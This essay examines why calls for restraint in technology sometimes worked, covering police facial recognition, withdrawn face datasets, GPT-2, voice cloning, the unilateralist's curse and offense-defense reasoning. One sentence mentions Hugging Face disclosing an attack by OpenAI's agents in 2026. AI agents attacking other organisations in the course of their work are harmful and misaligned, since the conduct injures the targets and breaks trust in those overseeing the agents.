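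The research probably still helps explain why the companies gave up this particular product, and the protests why they did so that June. The protests were about police violence, and the companies could have responded with donations or statements of support. But by then critics had spent two years presenting facial recognition as a racial issue. Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it to federal agencies. It is hard to say whether, without the protests, the companies would have acted a year or two later or not at all.

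### The limits since 2020

The commitments were narrower than many headlines suggested. IBM gave up only "general purpose" facial recognition software, and ASIS International notes that IBM would continue to support existing clients. In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric system for Britain's Home Office that would include face matching for the police. IBM argued that the contract was consistent with its 2020 letter because the system was not for mass surveillance.

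Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely in 2021. In early 2024, a US government disclosure listed an FBI project that used Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. Amazon replied that the pause covered only police comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that Rekognition had many other functions. If so, Amazon could let the FBI use Rekognition for those other functions without breaking its promise.

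Microsoft has gone furthest. In 2022 it began to retire the features of its face service that guessed people's gender, age and emotions. Gender Shades had tested the gender feature, and Microsoft had just spent years improving it. In 2024 it also changed the terms of its hosted OpenAI models to ban American police from using them for facial recognition.

None of the three companies seems to have publicly abandoned its limit by late 2026, but what they supply under private contracts is hard to check. Even if all three complied fully, police could still buy facial recognition from Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs copied from the internet, and from several established suppliers of biometric systems. The withdrawals therefore caused little delay for police forces willing to change supplier.

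### Withdrawn face datasets

Critics also objected to how researchers had gathered the large collections of photographs that facial recognition programs learn from. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million pictures from the internet. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey showed that it included private individuals who had not consented, as well as celebrities. According to BusinessDay, the companies that had used it included IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and Megvii. DukeMTMC contained video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus, for research on tracking a person from one camera to the next.

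Both datasets disappeared from their official websites in 2019. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". Criticism was probably the real cause, since the removal came within days of a critical report and the end of a challenge would be an odd reason to delete a dataset. Harvey's investigation prompted Duke to examine its project, but the university's existing rules gave it a reason to act. Duke found that the researchers had broken its ethics board's rules by filming outdoors and by publishing the data without protections.

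To study what happened next, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, searched for papers that cited either withdrawn dataset, a third called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or a derivative (a dataset or model made from one of the originals). Peng then read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which data each used. The sample included about a fifth of the papers for each withdrawn dataset.

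| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derived datasets | 17 | 72 |
| Models already trained on the data | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is representative, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 365 times in papers from the year after the withdrawals. Peng and colleagues think these numbers are too low, because they could not find every derivative.

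Most uses of DukeMTMC came through one derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, which contains cropped pictures of the same people. Its creators had left it online. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, reported an earlier count of 135 papers using DukeMTMC, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. It called the removal of DukeMTMC "only a cosmetic response to ethical concerns".

Deleting the photographs does not change the weights of models already trained on them. A company can download such a model and use it to recognise its own customers or employees without having a copy of MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues found models trained on the dataset still available in 20 public code repositories.

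Licences did little to prevent this. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with the photographs, but only three of the 21 code collections that Peng and colleagues originally identified kept that restriction. Nine explicitly permitted commercial use and nine had no licence. In an online discussion of the issue, one person said that almost everyone assumes a dataset's licence does not apply to models, because it would be "extremely inconvenient" if it did. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests why the restriction had so little effect.

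The withdrawals may still have had an effect that the study didn't detect. Some of the papers from 2020 must have reported work that began before the datasets came down in April 2019. There is also no estimate of how many papers would have used the data if it had stayed online. A student who asked on Reddit for a copy of DukeMTMC described being "stuck" in the search for good data, so the withdrawal inconvenienced at least one person. Comparing the withdrawn datasets with similar ones that stayed online, over several more years, would give a better idea of the effect.

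### Would a clearer request have worked?

Neither Microsoft nor Duke's researchers asked people to stop using the data. The dataset websites went blank or offline, and Duke's apology appeared in a student newspaper, so users may not have known anything was wrong. *Mitigating Dataset Harms* argues that the lack of explanation lost one of the two benefits of a withdrawal, because a clear explanation could have influenced researchers who still had copies.

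In 2020 two researchers showed that Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the internet, contained slurs and offensive images. Its creators withdrew it, explained why and asked everyone to delete their copies. But in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) list it among the withdrawn datasets still in wide circulation. They add that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets drawn from it, remained in use. The request may have persuaded some people, but Luccioni and colleagues do not count how many.

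"A Framework for Deprecating Datasets" reports that somebody uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it. To make withdrawals easier to notice, it proposes a standard report explaining each one, a permanent identifier for every dataset and a central register of their status. The register would help researchers who want to comply, but others could ignore it unless conferences and journals checked submissions against it. The NeurIPS code of ethics now tells authors to avoid datasets that their creators have withdrawn, but reviewers can easily miss a derivative dataset with a different name.

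The curators of ImageNet, one of the most influential image collections, revised it instead of withdrawing it. They removed more than 600,000 images in 2019, after critics attacked its labels for people, and later blurred faces that appeared incidentally. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis that includes the audit of Tiny Images, credits that audit with inspiring the blurring and a new dataset without people in it. That is a claim about the thesis's own influence, and other critics had been pressing ImageNet since 2019. Revising a dataset gives researchers a replacement, which neither Microsoft nor Duke offered, but older copies of ImageNet still have the original faces.

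A medical example from 2026 suggests that withdrawals remain haphazard. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student, and his supervisor, Barnett, traced two doubtful collections of patient data from Kaggle, Google's dataset-sharing website. Nobody could establish where the data came from, which put its reliability in question. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, the data had reached published prediction models and, in some cases, clinical use. Gibson and Barnett's work led journals to retract several papers, whereas researchers who used MS-Celeb-1M did not face retractions.

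Kaggle did remove another questionable stroke dataset that July, but for copyright infringement, as Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports. The Stroke Prediction Dataset, which had contributed to one of the retractions, was still online. Earlier that month, researchers had defended using it in a new preprint because it was "widely adopted" and had appeared in more than 100 research articles. They took that figure from Barnett's count, which was meant to show how far the unreliable data had spread.

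## Why some appeals worked and others did not

Appeals for restraint have worked best when one organisation could make the change by itself and someone with power over it wanted the change. They have achieved little when many independent groups each had to give up something valuable. Appeals are often limited by how much one organisation controls. Kaggle, for example, could delete a dataset from its own site but not from other people's computers.

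| Case | Who asked | For what | Who could refuse | Others able to build it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redmon's exit, 2020 | Redmon | More thought about harm | Every researcher in the field | Many groups | No observable change |
| Faces from voices, 2019 | Outside critics | An end to such research | Authors and conferences | Many groups | No observable change |
| VASA-1, 2024 | Microsoft itself | No public release | Only Microsoft | Several groups | Delayed by at most two to nine months; product reshaped |
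| Civitai, 2025 | Payment companies, alongside a new law | Limits on models of real people | Civitai, at the risk of losing payments | Anyone with a good graphics card | Site reshaped; copies remained |
| Voice Engine, 2024 | OpenAI itself | No general release | Only OpenAI | Many groups | Reshaped, with a consent recording |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Similar caution from others | Every group able to copy it | More than five groups | Delayed by four to seven months |
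| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic itself | Early access for defenders | Only Anthropic | A few companies | Public version delayed by 63 days and reshaped |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Six months without more powerful models | Each leading laboratory | A handful of laboratories | No observable change |
| Calls to slow down, 2026 | Laboratory staff and executives | A slower pace, or the means to slow down | Each leading laboratory | A handful of laboratories | One training run delayed by at least six weeks |
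| Impact statements, 2020 | NeurIPS | A passage on consequences | Authors, by writing a token sentence | Varied | No observable change |
| Ethics flags, 2022–2026 | ICLR reviewers | Repair of a specific problem | Authors, by submitting elsewhere | Varied | 17% of traced papers reshaped |
| Stanford's funding review | A panel of professors | A safer project design | Researchers, by giving up the grant | Varied | Some projects reshaped |
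| KAIST boycott, 2018 | 56 researchers | A promise about autonomous weapons | KAIST | Other weapons developers | A pledge; no observable change in the research |
| Gender Shades, 2018 | Two researchers | Fewer errors on darker-skinned women | Three companies | Many, but each had to fix its own product | Reshaped |
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | Researchers, shareholders and protesters | An end to sales to police | Three companies | Several suppliers | Sales reshaped; little delay for police |
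| Face datasets, 2019 | Outside critics | Respect for consent | The creators and everyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy | No clear change in use |

None of these capabilities disappeared. Civitai came closest to stopping one when it excluded models designed to depict minors, a rule backed by criminal law.

Sixteen cases are too few to separate the causes statistically, and the favourable conditions tend to occur together. Stanford's panel, for example, influenced who got funding, asked for specific changes and did so before the work began.

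### The unilateralist's curse

OpenAI's example led several groups to hold back models like GPT-2, until two students published theirs. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is likely to happen even when everyone means well. They imagine a group in which any member can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and will do so only if it seems good for everyone. Each member estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, most members will probably see that. But the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone overestimates the value enough to go ahead, even if the average estimate is sensible.

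Suppose each of n actors independently releases a model with probability p. The chance that all refrain is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Actors able to release | Chance of a release if p is 5% | If an appeal halves p to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |

Persuasion therefore matters most when there are few actors. With 200 actors, an appeal would have to cut p to about 0.26%, a twentieth of its original value, to bring the risk down to 40%. Voice cloning is probably closer to this case than to the case with five actors, because a university laboratory with four graphics cards can build a good model.

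Having few actors helps an appeal only if they are already reluctant. Few laboratories could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 in 2023, but those few had strong commercial reasons to do so. If each of five laboratories has a 90% chance of going ahead, an appeal that cuts this to 45% still leaves a 95% chance that at least one does. A joint pause is also hard to secure, because one refusal can prevent it. If each of the five has an 80% chance of accepting, the chance that all five accept is only 33%.

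These figures assume that the groups decide independently. Shared norms can change the result a great deal. Suppose 20 groups follow the same rule, and there is a 5% chance that the rule permits release. Each group still has a 5% chance of releasing, but the chance that any of them does is now 5% instead of 64%. If one of the 20 ignores the rule and decides alone, the risk is still only about 10%. AI21 and Hugging Face did something like this when they followed OpenAI's policy. But norms can also raise the risk. Machine learning's tradition of publishing almost everything makes every group more willing to release.

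Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position talk to each other, discount their own optimism or defer to the group. In one example, the true value and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Most people will not do such calculations, so a simpler rule may be more useful, such as accepting a majority vote while continuing to argue against it.

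A precedent comes from biology. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could meet to discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines, so it lasted slightly longer than the pause requested in the 2023 letter. The researchers who had to stop had agreed to do so, and they knew what would end the moratorium.

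*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the theory, arguing that people who defied their contemporaries, such as Harriet Tubman, have often done a great deal of good, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The theory also applies only if everyone wants the common good. It is a fairly good fit for the students who copied GPT-2, since they thought publishing was safer, but a worse fit for a company that profits from a release, because better information about the harm may not change the company's decision.

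### What gave some appeals more force

Appeals seem to have worked best when the people making them controlled something the recipient needed. Recipients tend to change what the people with that control can check, and often little else. At NeurIPS, far fewer authors discussed the consequences of their work once the conference stopped requiring it. The requirement had mostly produced text, which was all reviewers could check. Payment companies could see whether Civitai still listed the models they objected to.

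Pressure can also make managers listen to a concern they already know about. Chappidi and Singh reviewed why organisations drop AI systems and note that some take an ethical problem seriously only when employees, customers or campaigners raise it.

Employees have some control because companies need their labour. After staff protests, Google stopped supplying the US military with AI that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Widder and colleagues point out that this was politically difficult but easy to carry out, because Google only had to let a contract expire. The leaders of an open-source project cannot cut off supply this way once other people have copied the code.

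Even if most researchers refuse to do a kind of work, enough others may be willing to do it elsewhere. In the survey *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 225 of 306 machine learning researchers opposed others working on lethal autonomous weapons. Of those 225, 75% said they would actively avoid such a project, which is 55% of all respondents. The share of all respondents who opposed the work and would avoid it was 29% for military surveillance and 10% for military logistics. These are stated intentions, and a good salary would presumably change some people's minds. A boycott by 55% of researchers would make hiring harder, but a weapons project needs only a small part of the other 45%.

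Narrow requests are easier to grant, though partly because they require less. Buolamwini and Gebru identified an error that companies could fix and outsiders could measure again. KAIST's critics also made a narrow request, but they had no way to check whether the university kept its promise. A request that is easy to meet and to check has the best chance of changing a product. The 2023 letter's signatories asked for a large concession and set a threshold that outsiders could not measure.

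The best time to call for restraint is hard to judge. Stanford's panel could influence designs that ICLR's reviewers saw only after the work was done, but people who object early have less evidence of harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this trade-off, with society learning about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Waiting delays the benefits, but development is risky because nobody can undo it. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later if the technology proves too dangerous.

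By this standard, *Technology Speed Limits* considers the 2023 letter premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, so that judgement may already need revising. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns against waiting too long. As AI chips spread to more countries and companies automate their research, governments may lose the ability to restrain AI, or keep it only by making great sacrifices, even if everyone by then agrees that restraint is necessary. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how far the chips can spread before this happens.

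Commercial interest usually favours development, and the companies that accepted limits often had little to lose. IBM's facial recognition business reportedly earned little, and consent recordings protect OpenAI from lawsuits. Maas, writing on Verfassungsblog, finds that technologies have been easier to give up when they took long to develop, had uncertain rewards and earned nothing along the way. Control by a single institution and public aversion also helped. Maas considers these conditions absent or weaker in AI, whose developers can sell each intermediate model.

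Law can bind people whom an appeal does not persuade. It also applies to competitors, so a company that complies need not fear that a domestic rival will gain by ignoring the rule. Chappidi and Singh describe companies that avoid developing systems in regions with strict rules. Those companies may build the same systems elsewhere, so national law can change where a capability appears without stopping it. Researchers' appeals can still matter if they help lead to laws, though this influence is hard to trace.

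### Would someone have built it anyway?

Some members of the face-swapping project that Widder and colleagues studied believed that deepfakes would develop with or without them. At US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, industry representatives likewise described AI as unstoppable. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), this belief influenced how senators saw their role, and Senator Richard Blumenthal used it to argue that pausing AI was unfeasible. If enough lawmakers and engineers give up for this reason, their inaction helps make the prediction true.

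The claim combines three questions: whether a capability will ever exist, when it will arrive and what form it will take.

The best evidence that someone else will make a discovery if one researcher abandons it comes from research on independent discovery. Drawing on several studies, Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* estimates that another team makes the same discovery at about the same time in 2% to 3% of cases. In structural biology, the figure was 2.9% of proteins. If that chance stays at 2% to 3% a year after a researcher drops an idea, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years.

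The figures that seem encouraging for restraint describe typical papers, but scientists compete much harder for results they expect to be important. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. An idea with a 10% chance of rediscovery each year has only a 12% chance of remaining unpublished after 20 years. Text generators and voice cloners had obvious uses and many teams working on them, so their yearly chance of rediscovery was presumably higher still.

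The best case against inevitability comes from technologies that people expected but never built, or built and gave up. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller designed.

Some of Maas's examples are more convincing than others. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries are at least as plausible a reason. The nuclear cases are stronger. Most states that considered building the bomb did not, but several did, so restraint affected who had the weapon more than whether it existed.

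People who call a technology inevitable often concede that restraint would delay it. Participants in the face-swapping project said that stopping their work would "only" delay the technology. A delay of some months is a real effect, but its value depends on how defenders use the time. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, suspects that major types of technology eventually appear one way or another, but thinks people can probably have a big influence on their timing, order and details.

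The third question offers the most room for influence, as Ovadya's essay in MIT Technology Review suggested. OpenAI's consent recordings and Microsoft's ready-made faces support his view, at least for hosted products.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) suggests that losing even one leading scientist can change a field's direction. It compares the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists survived. Former collaborators published less after the deaths. Articles by non-collaborators rose by 8.6% on average, according to an earlier version of the paper. Many of these non-collaborators came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their articles were unusually likely to be highly cited.

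This finding suggests that researchers may not stop a field by leaving it, since others may take the opportunity to enter, but also that the newcomers do different work. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised in other ways. A researcher who resigns in protest also differs from one who dies, because the protester can keep arguing or help build an alternative.

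The argument that others will publish anyway has another weakness. If everyone in a field relies on it, no one withholds anything, even if they would all prefer restraint. Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should leave it out of their decisions and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question is useful for setting a norm but less so for predicting the effect of one group's decision, since a group that withholds a model while others publish achieves little delay and still deprives defenders of the model.

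### When publication helps defenders

The people who withheld GPT-2 and the people who copied it disagreed partly about whether publication would help attackers or defenders more. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, this depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication and whether they could use it. For defenders, it also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how easily it can spread.

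Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers publish. A new idea is most useful to experts who had narrowly missed it. Code helps people who could not have written their own, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

Disclosure suits software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The main remedy was to replace whole systems of locks, one building at a time, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Instructions for enriching uranium are an extreme case, because they would help a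 country build a bomb while giving its neighbour little help in surviving an attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that AI research is less favourable to defenders than computer security, because misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Voice cloning works for fraud because people trust familiar voices, and a software update can't change that. Detection also has practical limits, since a phone company would need to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Publishing a detector can also help forgers. When the Grover team used a detector to filter its generator's fake articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them.

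Their reasoning explains why publicity worked well for Gender Shades. Three companies controlled the faulty software, and each could fix it centrally. Voice cloning is closer to the master key example, so OpenAI had a stronger case for withholding Voice Engine, although similar tools were already available.

Mythos Preview complicates the contrast with computer security that Shevlane and Dafoe drew in 2020, when people found software flaws much more slowly. Patches still work, but disclosure becomes riskier when AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can fix them.

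The framework covers only deliberate misuse and defences against it. Publication also speeds up useful research and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a laboratory could reasonably publish something that helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

### Restraint that nobody hears about

Famous appeals are a biased sample because people write open letters about technologies that look important. Clancy's evidence suggests that many teams pursue these at once, so one group's restraint has the least effect on them. Restraint could have far more effect on an obscure idea whose importance nobody has recognised. If such an idea has a 2.5% chance of rediscovery each year, dropping it causes an average delay of about 40 years, compared with ten years if the chance is 10%. Nobody would organise a campaign against such a project, and even the researcher who dropped it might never learn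 how much difference that made.

The public record also over-represents systems that already exist. Only 5% of the abandoned systems that Chappidi and Singh found in their incident database ended at the proposal stage, and another 5% during a pilot.

Surveys can uncover some of the projects that end earlier. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) drew on interviews with 41 academic researchers about work considered too sensitive, dangerous or taboo. CBS News reported that half felt constrained by formal limits, and even more by unspoken rules about what they could study. However, controversy does not always discourage researchers. Kempner also surveyed researchers whose grants had become the subject of a political dispute in the United States. Four left academia, but 10% of respondents became more committed to completing their research, according to Medical Xpress (2008).

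More recent figures suggest that researchers drop work quite often under pressure. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* describes a survey of American scientists covering the period since January 2025. More than a third had abandoned plans to research at least one topic because they feared consequences for their work or careers. Almost half had reframed their topics, and over half had reviewed or changed key words in their proposals. The survey shows that pressure can end many projects with little public trace, and that it can suppress useful research as easily as harmful research. But these scientists feared political punishment, so the survey does not show that ethical appeals would have the same effect.

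Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology* found that significant numbers of British technology workers had left jobs they thought could harm people or society. Forbes, in a passage Christian reproduces, reported from the same survey that 59% of those working on AI had experience of products they felt might be harmful. These findings do not show how many of the products the workers' employers cancelled.

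No one seems to have published a survey of a representative sample of machine learning researchers on whether an appeal led them to drop a project. Structural biology has a better record of work before publication. Scientists deposit protein structures confidentially in a shared database, so economists could see when two teams had solved the same structure independently. The nearest equivalents in machine learning are probably grant applications and confidential conference submissions, but these would not include projects that researchers dropped before writing them down.
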